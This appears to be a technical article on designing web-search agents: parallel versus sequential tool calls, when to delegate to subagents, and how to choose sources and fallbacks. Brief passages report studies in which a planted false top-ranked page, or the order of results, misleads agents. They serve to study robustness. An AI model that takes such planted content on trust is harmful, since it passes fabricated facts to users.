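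The effect of depth is well outside these margins. With one call per turn, raising the limit from 10 turns to 150 added 26 points. The drop in the number of turns also looks reliable. At every limit of 25 turns or more, each increase in width lowered the average number of turns, and at a limit of 100, making three calls per turn nearly halved it.

The accuracy gains from width at the two lowest turn limits are probably real, although at 12 and 13 points they fall just short of the margin for independent runs. At a limit of 10 turns, scores rise steadily across all five widths, and a trend that strong would appear by chance only about 4% of the time even if the runs were independent. At 25 turns, all four wider settings score higher than the single call.

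No difference in accuracy between widths passes the test at limits of 50 turns or more, not even the drop from 68% to 60% between three and five calls at 100 turns. One-call agents scored 70% with a limit of 150 turns and 67% with 300. Extra turns should rarely make an agent worse, so the 3-point drop gives some idea of the noise.

Lin and colleagues also ran a parallel version on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and scored 62.2%, compared with the 54.9% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The margin of error is under ±3 points, so sampling doesn't explain the gap. But OpenAI used a different system with its own tools, so the comparison can't show that parallel calls caused the gain. Testing that would require running Lin and colleagues' system on the full benchmark with one call per turn.

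### Why width can raise accuracy

Part of the explanation is that a wider agent makes more searches before it runs out of turns. Multiplying the width by the average number of turns gives a rough count of the calls. Three of the runs made nearly the same number of calls.

| Calls per turn | Turn limit | Average turns | Approximate calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45.7 | 46 | 66% |
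| 3 | 25 | 16.0 | 48 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.1 | 46 | 53% |

For the same total number of calls, making three calls per turn worked about as well as making one, and took roughly a third of the turns. Making five per turn worked less well, probably because nine turns are too few for many BrowseComp questions, where a later search needs a name from an earlier one. On this evidence, searching in parallel mainly lets an agent fit its searches into fewer turns, up to a limit.

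Searching in parallel can also improve the queries. One question in the study is about a football match played between 1990 and 1994, with conditions on the referee, the yellow cards and a substitution for an injury. The agent with one call per turn put nearly everything into a single query and got poor results: "match report", "Brazilian referee", yellow cards, four substitutions, the first 25 minutes, injury, and a string of years. The agent with parallel calls searched for the matches refereed by José Roberto Wright at the 1990 World Cup and, in the same turn, for those refereed by Renato Marsiglia at the 1994 World Cup.

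The second pair of queries is better because each one is for a single list that someone is likely to have published. They also replace the description "Brazilian referee" with names, and a page about a match is more likely to contain the referee's name than his nationality. Once the agent has the lists, it can check the cards and substitutions match by match.

An agent could have run these queries one per turn, searching for Wright first and Marsiglia second. But an agent with only one call per turn has a reason to put every condition into that call. The instruction to search widely also leads the agent to split the question, because it has to find something different to ask in each of its three queries.

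Lin and colleagues found other cases in which the extra calls led the agent to a more authoritative source or exposed an unreliable result. They picked these cases by reading trajectories, so the cases show how extra parallel calls can help, but not how often they do.

### Why too much width can hurt

The agents with the most calls per turn used their additional calls poorly. At a limit of 100 turns, the agent with eight calls per turn made well over 100 calls per question and scored 63%, while the agent with one call per turn made about 46 and scored 66%. Even if the difference in scores is due to chance, most of the additional searching achieved nothing.

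The instruction to make at least eight calls per turn is one likely cause. Early in a search there may well be eight different things to look up, but later the agent often has only one candidate and one clue left to check, so it must invent seven more queries. It also has to write all the queries before seeing any results, whereas with one call per turn it could use the first result to write a better second query.

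The unnecessary results then stay in the context window and can distract the model from relevant evidence. Lin and colleagues' agent had no method for removing old material. In *FlashResearch*, Nie, Lipka and colleagues (2025) saw diminishing returns in a related task, writing research reports. Report quality rose considerably when an existing system opened two subquestions instead of one at each level of its search, and kept rising up to four, after which the gains tapered off. When they made the search deeper instead, relevance and faithfulness to sources peaked at three levels and then fell, as peripheral and repetitive material diluted the main evidence.

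One remedy is to condense the results before the model continues. The MultiSearch system in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) writes queries from several perspectives at each step, then merges the results into a shorter text. It outperformed strong earlier methods on seven question-answering test sets.

Another is to change the width during the search. Lin and colleagues compared five schedules on the same 100 questions, with GPT-5.

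| Schedule | Calls per turn | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one | 1 throughout | 66% | 45.7 |
| Constant, three | 3 throughout | 68% | 23.8 |
| Ascending | 1 up to turn 25, 2 up to turn 50, then 3 | 63% | 36.5 |
| Descending | 3 up to turn 25, 2 up to turn 50, then 1 | 74% | 23.5 |
| Automatic | 1 to 4, chosen by the model | 72% | 26.6 |

Starting wide and narrowing later did best, which makes sense because an agent has to find candidates before it can check them. The evidence for an advantage is weak, though. The descending schedule beat the constant three by 6 points, which is within the margin of error, and the two schedules are identical for the first 25 turns. The descending runs lasted 23.5 turns on average, so many must have ended before the schedule narrowed, and any real advantage must come from the longer runs. The 11-point gap between the descending and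 ascending schedules is stronger evidence, although it is also within the margin of error for independent runs.

In the automatic schedule, the model estimated its progress as a percentage before each turn and had instructions to make more calls early on. It got two fewer questions right out of 100 than the descending schedule, from which Lin and colleagues conclude that models can't choose the best width themselves. With a difference that small, the automatic schedule may be just as good.

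Some newer models already run fewer searches at once as they go, without such an instruction. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counted the calls several models made while searching a library of mathematical proofs. Most made more calls per turn in the first rounds than later. The number of simultaneous searches varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 ran three in 77% of its search turns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran two in 82%, while Gemini 3 Flash ran more than one in only 8%.

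### Pruning branches during the search

Fixed schedules don't adjust to what the searches have found. The ParallelResearch system stops parts of a search once they have found enough. *Efficient Tree-Structured Deep Research with Adaptive Resource Allocation*, presented by Nie, Lipka and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes the system. Their 2025 paper called it FlashResearch.

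1. A planner splits the question into subquestions. It normally opens up to four and can open six if the topic is broad.
2. Each subquestion gets its own search, which can lead to further subquestions, so the work grows into a tree.
3. The system may start these further searches before it has decided whether they are needed. If they turn out to be unnecessary, it discards them.
4. Every 8 seconds, a model gives each branch two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well the findings meet the branch's goal and one for their quality. If both reach 0.8, the system stops the branch and everything below it.
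5. All searches go into a shared pool and start when there is capacity. A search whose own prerequisite is finished doesn't wait for slower searches elsewhere in the tree.

In the museum example, step 5 would let the search for the architect's birthplace start at 20 seconds instead of 30.

The researchers compared the system with GPT-Researcher, the program they had built it on, using 100 questions that called for written reports. A language model gave each report a score out of 100.

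| System | Quality after 2 minutes | Quality after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 76.1 | 81.2 |
| Parallel, without planner or pruning | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Full system | 82.1 | 85.4 |

The full system scored slightly higher after 2 minutes than GPT-Researcher did after 10, which is the basis for the claimed speedup of up to five times. Most of the improvement came from running searches in parallel. The planner and pruning together added 1.4 points after 2 minutes and almost nothing after 10.

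On a second set of report-writing tasks, without a fixed time limit, the full system took 368 seconds and GPT-Researcher took 554. The version without the planner or pruning took 207 seconds and scored only slightly lower for quality (41.3 against 41.9). Its citations were also more accurate, with 70% supporting the claim they were attached to, compared with 58% for the full system and 66% for GPT-Researcher.

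Pruning might work better for a factual lookup than for a report, because a lookup has a clearer finishing point. It is also riskier, since a branch can score above 0.8 for finding one plausible figure, and stopping it then prevents it from finding a second source that contradicts the first.

### Later tests

Several agents from 2026 combine parallel and sequential search and score well. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO, 2026) draws up a plan, runs every subtask that is ready and revises the plan at intervals. With a limit of 100 turns, it used 70.7% fewer turns on BrowseComp than the older MiroThinker-v1.0 and was more accurate. In *Hybrid Deep Searcher*, Ko et al. (2026) report that their agent beat the best earlier systems by 15.9 F1 points on FanOutQA, whose questions require many separate lookups, and by 11.5 on part of BrowseComp. F1 penalizes both missing and incorrect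 items. These agents also had their own training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of running searches in parallel.

A test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CHART*, comes closer. They trained two versions of the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same data with the same reward. One version could make one search per turn for up to 25 turns, and the other could make up to five searches per turn for up to five turns. Each could therefore make up to 25 searches, and on 150 test questions they made almost the same number.

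| | One call per turn | Up to five calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Searches | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Turns | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Tokens read | 67,000 | 26,500 |
| Tokens written | 2,100 | 2,200 |

The difference in accuracy is six questions, which could easily be chance, since the margin is about ±11 percentage points for independent runs. The difference in text read is much larger. The sequential version read two and a half times as much, because a model that makes one call at a time has to process the whole trajectory again in every turn. Both versions ran the same number of searches, so the parallel version didn't read less by searching less.

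Both of those versions were small models. The strongest models now score above 90% on BrowseComp, so width can't improve accuracy much on that test. Width can still reduce time and cost, because those savings come from the structure of the loop.

Newer models can also batch their work by writing code. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks in a simulated game, music service and meeting program. When the models could write programs that called the tools, they issued an average of 16 tool calls per task instead of 60, and took 9.9 turns instead of 14.9. The average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, partly because programs are good at counting and filtering. Unlike a set of parallel calls, a program can use the result of one call in the next, all within a single turn. This works well with a database, which returns values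 in a fixed format, but on the open web the model usually has to read a page before it knows what to search for next.

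## When should subgoals go to separate agents?

Parallel calls save time, but one agent still has to read everything they return. If it opens three pages in a turn, the text of all three enters its context window and stays there. A lead agent can instead give a subgoal to a subagent, which runs its own loop in a separate context window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each subagent also has its own instructions and tools, according to the documentation.

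| | Parallel calls in one agent | Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Each part is | One search or one page | A loop of searches and pages |
| It starts from | A query | A written brief |
| The main agent receives | The full results | A summary |
| The retrieved text fills | The main agent's context window | The subagent's context window |

A subagent can follow a short chain of searches without involving the lead agent. In the museum example, one subagent could find the architect and then the architect's birthplace while others looked up the visitor numbers and the floor area. But the lead agent receives only what the subagents report, so it has to search again if it needs a detail that a summary leaves out.

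### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which gives subgoals to separate agents. Anthropic built it for open-ended research that ends in a written report, but most of the design would also work for a factual lookup.

1. The lead agent thinks through an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside the context window. The system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, and without the saved copy the plan could disappear with it.
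2. The lead agent writes a brief for each part and starts the subagents, usually three to five at a time.
3. Each subagent searches on its own, often with three or more tool calls at once. After each batch of results it considers how good they are, what is missing and what to search for next.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. If they fall short, it starts more subagents or changes its plan.
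5. Once the lead agent has enough, the system passes everything to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find the exact place that supports each claim.

Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex requests. The citation pass runs after the research loop ends, so it attaches sources to an answer rather than looking for a better one.

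A subagent begins with an empty context window, so the brief has to supply everything it needs. Anthropic lists four parts: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin add a stopping point. Their example of a good brief asks for at most five claims, each with its web address and the exact supporting passage, and ends the search at three sources. For the UniCredit half of the bank comparison, a brief on these lines might be:

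| Part of the brief | Text |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find how many branches the whole UniCredit group had at the end of 2025 |
| Output | The number, its date, what the source counts as a branch, the exact sentence and the page address |
| Sources | The group's annual report first, then its quarterly results |
| Boundaries | Leave CITIC to the other subagent, and don't report one country's subsidiary as the group |
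| Stopping point | One clear statement from the group itself, or five failed searches |

Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic found that agents are poor judges of how much effort a question deserves, and wrote guidelines into the lead agent's prompt. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten subagents. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post on the system, quotes another part of the prompt, in which the lead agent must start several subagents at once, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, by contrast, learned to delegate in training.)

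Under these guidelines, comparing CITIC and UniCredit could take 20 to 60 tool calls. That is a lot for two numbers that the banks publish, and one agent making parallel calls could probably find and check both with fewer.

Anthropic's own example suits subagents much better. The task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system split the work among subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

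Suppose the task is to find the boards of 70 companies, and finding each board means reading 10,000 tokens. A single agent would have to read 700,000 tokens, three and a half times what its context window could hold. Ten subagents with seven companies each would read 70,000 tokens apiece. If each returned a list of 1,000 tokens, the lead agent would have only 10,000 tokens to read. Combining the lists is also trivial, because no company's board depends on another's.

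The example doesn't show that the task required subagents. The single agent in Anthropic's account searched sequentially, so some of the difference may come from parallel searching, which one agent can also do. A single agent could also have completed the task without keeping every page in context if it had saved each board to a file as it went.

### Division of labor or more computation?

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so it could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%.

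The multi-agent system also did far more work than the single agent. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the figure to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams of agents succeed mostly by using enough tokens to answer a hard question. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show whether a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

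In 2025, a single agent often couldn't use that many tokens because its context window filled up, and subagents were a practical way to keep going. Agents can now continue in other ways, such as compaction, and the best single agents score around 90% on BrowseComp. Scores can also improve without more tokens. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

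Teams still score somewhat higher. In the scores listed earlier, running several agents added 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be chance, and 5.3 points for Claude Mythos 5, which is too large to be chance. If those teams used several times as many tokens, as teams usually do, the extra computation may account for much of the gains. An experiment would have to give one agent and a team the same budget to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of using a team.

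### Experiments with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and limit on total iterations, so each team member had fewer iterations than a single agent. Three of the task sets show how much the results varied.

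| Arrangement | BrowseComp-Plus (lookup) | Finance Agent (financial analysis) | PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31.8% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Lead agent with subagents | 31.9% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Agents that confer as equals | 34.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Agents with no contact | 21% | 55% | 17.0% |

On the financial tasks, the team with a lead agent did 80.8% better than the single agent, in relative terms. Both worked under the same limits, so more computation can't easily explain a gain that large, and dividing the work must have helped. These tasks require several kinds of evidence, such as merger news and regulatory filings, that different agents can collect separately. The single agent went through them in turn and covered each too thinly.

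The Minecraft tasks are sequential, and every kind of team did worse on them than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which all of them could already see) to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents added messages but nothing useful.

For lookup, the arrangement that Anthropic uses made no difference. Agents that conferred as equals scored 2.9 points higher than a single agent, but each model answered only 50 to 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly ±4 to ±6 points even when the nine models' results are pooled. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that equals generally work better than a lead agent. It reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat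 one another like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers.

The 11-point drop for agents that had no contact with each other is well outside the margin. In that arrangement, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so nothing filtered out a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The strongest models now answer around 90% of BrowseComp-Plus correctly, far above that level. But the threshold comes from a statistical model that was fitted to six quite different task sets and explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so it is a weak guide to any particular kind of question.

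Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens that a model uses for its intermediate reasoning. The questions needed several steps, but the models answered from memory, without search tools. With 500 thinking tokens, and averaged over four models and two test sets, the results were:

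| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 39.0% |
| Team working through the steps in order | 37.6% |
| Team working on the parts in parallel | 34.2% |

With only 100 thinking tokens, the team of agents working in sequence scored higher than the single agent (36.4% against 29.0%), but the models hardly reasoned at that budget. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

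Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that pass between the agents of a team. If the messages are made only from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. A single agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on M.

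Both conditions often fail in a search. Subagents read pages that the lead agent never opens, so their summaries add information that was not in its context. A single agent would have the theorem's advantage only if it held all of those pages at once and overlooked nothing. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a long or cluttered context makes a single agent miss things. Their result applies best to a question whose evidence fits comfortably in one context window.

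### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises developers to merge many of their subagents back into a single loop. The advice is for companies where each team has contributed its own subagent, so that the system resembles the organization chart. In several of these deployments, one agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often gave better results, faster and at lower cost. *Building agents* reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed, and it warns that details often get lost as agents pass information back and forth.

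Anthropic keeps subagents under three conditions:

- A single agent measurably gets worse because its context is too full.
- Several tasks have to run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that the system can discard afterward.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

A search agent may have only two tools, so it will seldom meet the last condition. A long list like the S&P 500 boards meets the first two. The article still gives the Research system as an example of Anthropic using subagents, so its advice doesn't reverse the 2025 account. The advice does rule out delegating a subgoal merely because it has a different topic.

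The technology writer Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, sums up the principle as dividing work by context instead of by subject. Independent lines of research suit separate agents, and so does a check by an agent deliberately given no information about the earlier work. Cornelißen also describes a customer-support agent that became faster after a merger but did harm by answering a question about a delivery date itself, when previously a shipping specialist had looked the date up. A merged search agent could make the same mistake by answering from memory instead of searching.

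Anthropic doesn't name the customers or publish their test results, and its article promotes the company's own migration tools. Still, other evidence points in the same direction. Cornelißen reports that in October the testing company Vals AI found hardly any improvement from teams of agents, at much higher cost.

### Subagents in coding

The most detailed recent comparison comes from coding. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification and scored them by the share of hidden tests the programs passed. Either a single agent worked alone, or a main agent could delegate to copies of the same model, which it did in every run. Each row covers 30 randomly chosen tasks.

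| Model and test set | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains range from about 1 to 5 points. More than half of the largest gain comes from a single task, on which the score rose from 13.0% to 87.7%. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Teams that used a cheaper model for the subagents scored below the single agent on both test sets and cost no less.

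On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents added 8.8 points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol. ProgramBench gives agents a working copy of the program they must rebuild, but single agents often stopped after comparing their work with it too few times. Adding one sentence that told the agent to study the original program's behavior first and check against it before finishing gained 6.7 points on average. This raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. The median gains differed more (4.9 points for subagents and 1.3 for the added sentence), so the sentence helped a lot on a few tasks and little on many. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points, as single agents worked longer before stopping.

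The costs probably carry over from coding to lookup better than the gains do. Each subagent has to read its own brief and build its own context whatever the task is, and the cost multiples are close to the nearly fourfold token use implied by Anthropic's figures. Code is harder to divide than a list of facts because its modules depend on one another and must fit together. Lyu and colleagues contrast coding with parallel search, where the parts don't need to be integrated and results are easier to verify.

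Results on the two coding test sets support that contrast. On NL2Repo, which tests each module separately, the teams had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for single agents. The teams had no early lead on ProgramBench, which tests the whole program and so gives no credit until the parts work together. A list of board members is like NL2Repo, since each company's row is right or wrong regardless of the others.

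The finding about checking is harder to apply to search, because a search agent has no working copy of the answer to compare with. NL2Repo also lacks one, and subagents didn't help more on its hard tasks. But search agents also stop too early, for instance when a list is incomplete, and telling one agent to keep checking is easier to try than adding subagents.

A fresh context may help a search that has got stuck. In one long coding run, an agent that resumed its old session spent the next hour on the one open item in its notes, and after six hours it passed no more tests than before. New sessions that started from the same code tried other things and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A search agent that has spent 40 turns on the wrong candidate could be stuck in the same way, and a subagent that receives the clues without the candidate might look elsewhere. Restarting a single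 agent would also provide a fresh context, and Lyu and colleagues found that new teams did no better than restarted single agents at equal cost.

### Which lookups suit subagents

Subagents are most useful when each part of a lookup involves a lot of reading, yields a short result and doesn't affect the other parts. Lookups that cover a long list fit this description best. The lead agent has to decide what belongs on the list first. If each subagent decides for itself which companies count as technology companies, for example, they will disagree about borderline cases.

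Comparing two published figures needs only parallel calls. There is more reason to use subagents when each side of the comparison takes many searches, as in working out which of two directors made more films in a certain town.

A chain usually belongs with one agent. The second step in the Joe Buck question needs only his father's name, and handing that name to another agent means writing a brief and a summary without saving any time. A later step may also need a detail that seemed unimportant earlier, which a single agent still has in its context.

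Sets of clues are the least obvious case. It makes more sense to split the work by candidate than by clue. One agent can search with the rare clues until it has a few candidates, then give each candidate to a separate subagent along with the full set of clues, so that each subagent can judge its candidate as a whole. If each clue went to a different subagent instead, one that knew only that the character is funny could return hundreds of names with no basis for choosing among them, and its shortlist could easily leave out Plastic Man.

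### How delegation goes wrong

Many failures start with a vague brief. Anthropic at first let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't see one another's work, so they couldn't notice the overlap or the gaps. Different job titles wouldn't have solved this, because a title like "researcher" doesn't tell an agent which years to cover.

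Separate agents can also return answers that can't be compared. For example, one subagent might count only CITIC's full branches while another counts every UniCredit outlet. Both can follow their briefs and miss the mismatch, because neither has seen the other bank's figures. The lead agent can prevent this by writing the same definition into both briefs, and can catch it by requiring each subagent to state what its source's figure includes.

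In the system Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't correct them while they ran, so one slow search could hold up everything else. Letting agents report and start new work at any time would avoid the wait, but would make it harder to keep their findings consistent. Early agents that exchanged frequent updates distracted one another.

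Summaries lose details even when the subagent has done its job well. CITIC's count of 773 branches dates from 2011. If a subagent reports only "773 branches", the lead agent can't see that the count is too old to use. Requiring the date and the exact source sentence helps with short answers. For longer results, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work to files and send the lead agent a reference, so the lead agent can open the original when it needs more than the summary.

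The lead agent also has to compare the results before it uses them. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures as a factor of 17.2 for agents with no contact and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent that checked their results. These factors describe wasted work, while the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

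## How does an agent choose its first source and its fallbacks?

An agent needs a source for each subgoal. A lead agent may name one in a brief, or a single agent may pick one from a page of search results. A good first choice saves turns, but the agent also needs a fallback in case that source fails.

### What makes a source primary

A source is primary only for particular facts. A bank's annual report is primary for the bank's own branch count but secondary for any estimate it gives of a competitor's market share. To find the primary source, an agent can ask who counted, measured or decided the thing in question. A university sets its own tuition, so its fee schedule is primary for what it charges. A personal blog is usually a weak source on medicine, but it is primary for what its author announced there.

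Some questions specify the source. In their study of wide and deep search, Lin and colleagues describe a question about what percentage of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held, according to United Nations data from 2021. The agent that made one tool call per turn queried the SDG API, a data interface for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, found a value of 22.25 for Northern Africa, and answered 22.25%. The agent that made parallel calls searched UN sources more widely and found the UN Statistical Yearbook. The 2022 and 2024 editions both gave 24.3% for 2021, which matched the test set's answer.

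Lin and colleagues call the first agent's source unofficial and credit parallel calls with finding a more credible one. But the UN runs an interface called the SDG API, so both figures probably come from the UN. The first agent's mistake was to stop at one official figure without learning that there was another.

Two official figures for the same year can differ because they refer to different months, with an election in between. One may also cover only lower houses, include a country that the other leaves out, or be a later revision. An agent should therefore record the date each figure refers to, its definition and its publication date.

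If the question specifies a date or definition, the agent should use the figure that matches it. If it doesn't, the agent can give the figure that best fits the wording and say what that figure counts. When nothing explains the difference, the agent should report both figures and their sources. Averaging them would give about 23.3%, which neither source supports.

### What steers the choice in practice

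Agents don't always work out who originated a fact before they search, and often take what the search engine ranks first. In 2025, Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its Research system consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank highly, over more authoritative sources further down the results. These included academic PDFs and personal blogs, according to the passage Willison quotes. Anthropic added rules about source quality to the prompts, which helped, but it doesn't report how often the problem occurred before or after.

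Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how much a single highly ranked false page lowers models' accuracy. They generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total and asked six models 587 questions about them. In half the runs, they placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first set of search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could keep searching and the true articles were still available. It averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it, so the conflict between sources hardly led it to search more. In a small check with the same search tool, people scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

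Newer models have the same weakness. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in small invented worlds. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Listing the wrong document above the right one instead of below it raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at the start, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The agents had only three tool calls, just enough to search once and open two documents, so the effect is probably smaller in a longer search.

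Tool descriptions also matter, because an agent with several tools chooses between them largely by their descriptions. Anthropic had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes. That figure measures speed, but a description can also guide the choice of source. For example, the description of a statistics interface could state which years and definitions it covers, and when to consult the yearbook instead.

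Models also favor some sites over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), 12 models chose products, hotels or academic papers for a user. When one item came from a favored source and the other from a disfavored one, the models chose the favored source's item about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one requirement fewer. Filling in missing information about the items reduced the effect, as did a prompt that countered the models' preconceptions. The study tested choices between items rather than lookups, but a similar preference could lead an agent to open a familiar encyclopedia before an unfamiliar statistical office's website.

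The simplest remedy is to name the primary source in the plan. A query for "UN Statistical Yearbook women parliament Northern Africa" depends less on the search ranking than a query for the percentage alone.

### Reading a snippet and opening the document

A search engine returns each result with a snippet, a short excerpt that may not contain the answer. The agent has to make another tool call to read the rest. *OpenResearcher* (2026) measured how much reading further helps by giving the model GPT-OSS-120B different tools on BrowseComp-Plus.

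| Tools | Accuracy | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 43.9% | 70.6 |
| Search and open | 56.4% | 53.6 |
| Search, open and find text within a page | 62.2% | 50.0 |

Letting agents open pages added 12.5 points and reduced the total number of calls, because agents that could only read snippets kept searching. The agent answered correctly 61.8% of the time when a document with the needed evidence appeared in the search results, and 86.7% of the time when it opened such a document. Part of that gap may be because an agent that recognizes the right page is already close to the answer.

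Snippets still help an agent decide what to open. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), removing 25-token snippets from the search results lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three document collections, and extra searching didn't make up for the loss.

Developers differ on when an agent should go beyond a search snippet and open the full document. The prompt in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) tells the agent to open documents "when snippets are insufficient", although its search tool already returns roughly the first 512 tokens of each document. A prompt in *CITECHOICE* (2026) forbids citing a snippet unless the system has also extracted the page. The stricter rule suits factual lookups better because a snippet can contain the right number without its date or definition, as with CITIC's 773 branches.

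An agent can open the right document and still give the wrong answer. In Xiao and Yu's test with the wrong document listed first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those 58. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials but gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. An instruction to open more pages might help Claude Opus 5 but would do little for MiniMax M2.5.

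### When the page reader fails

The tool that opens pages can return information that isn't in the source. In another case from Lin and colleagues, the agents had to find a tuition figure for Virginia Tech. Both found the right PDF, but the page reader failed to extract its text. It passed the empty result to a smaller model that was supposed to pick out the requested information, and that model invented a figure.

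The agent with one call per turn accepted the invented figure. The agent with parallel calls had tried several times to extract the information, and the results conflicted. It concluded that they were unreliable, started a new search and found the correct figure.

The repetition exposed the problem only because the invented figures differed. If the smaller model had produced the same plausible number each time, the agent would have had more reason to trust it. A safer page reader would return an error when it extracts no text and otherwise return the exact sentence containing the figure.

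An experiment in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) supports keeping the sources' original text. In AI-Q, a system that writes research reports, the lead agent normally received notes written by its subagents. When the researchers replaced these notes with extracts from the cited pages, citation recall (how fully the citations support the report) rose by 5%.

### A fallback order

When the first source fails, an agent can work through four steps, ordered to keep the search as close as possible to the origin of the fact.

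1. **Retry the same document.** The failure may be temporary, or it may lie in the page reader, and the document is still the best source. The second attempt should change something, for example by using another reader or asking for the exact sentence. One or two retries are enough.
2. **Find another copy of the same document.** An archived page or a PDF on another official site has the same author, figures and definitions. The agent has to check that it is the same edition, because an older copy may contain a figure that the publisher has since corrected.
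3. **Use an independent secondary source.** The agent now relies on someone else's reading or measurement of the fact, so this step comes after the copies. The best secondary sources say where their figure comes from and what date it applies to. That may also lead the agent back to a primary document it had missed.
4. **Say that the fact was not found.** The answer should list where the agent looked and give the nearest thing it found, such as the previous year's figure, clearly labeled. A guess would look just like a finding to the reader. This step also ends the search, which matters because Anthropic's early agents sometimes went on looking endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

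The first two steps help only when a document is missing or unreadable. If the agent has read the whole document and the fact isn't there, it should go straight to the third step.

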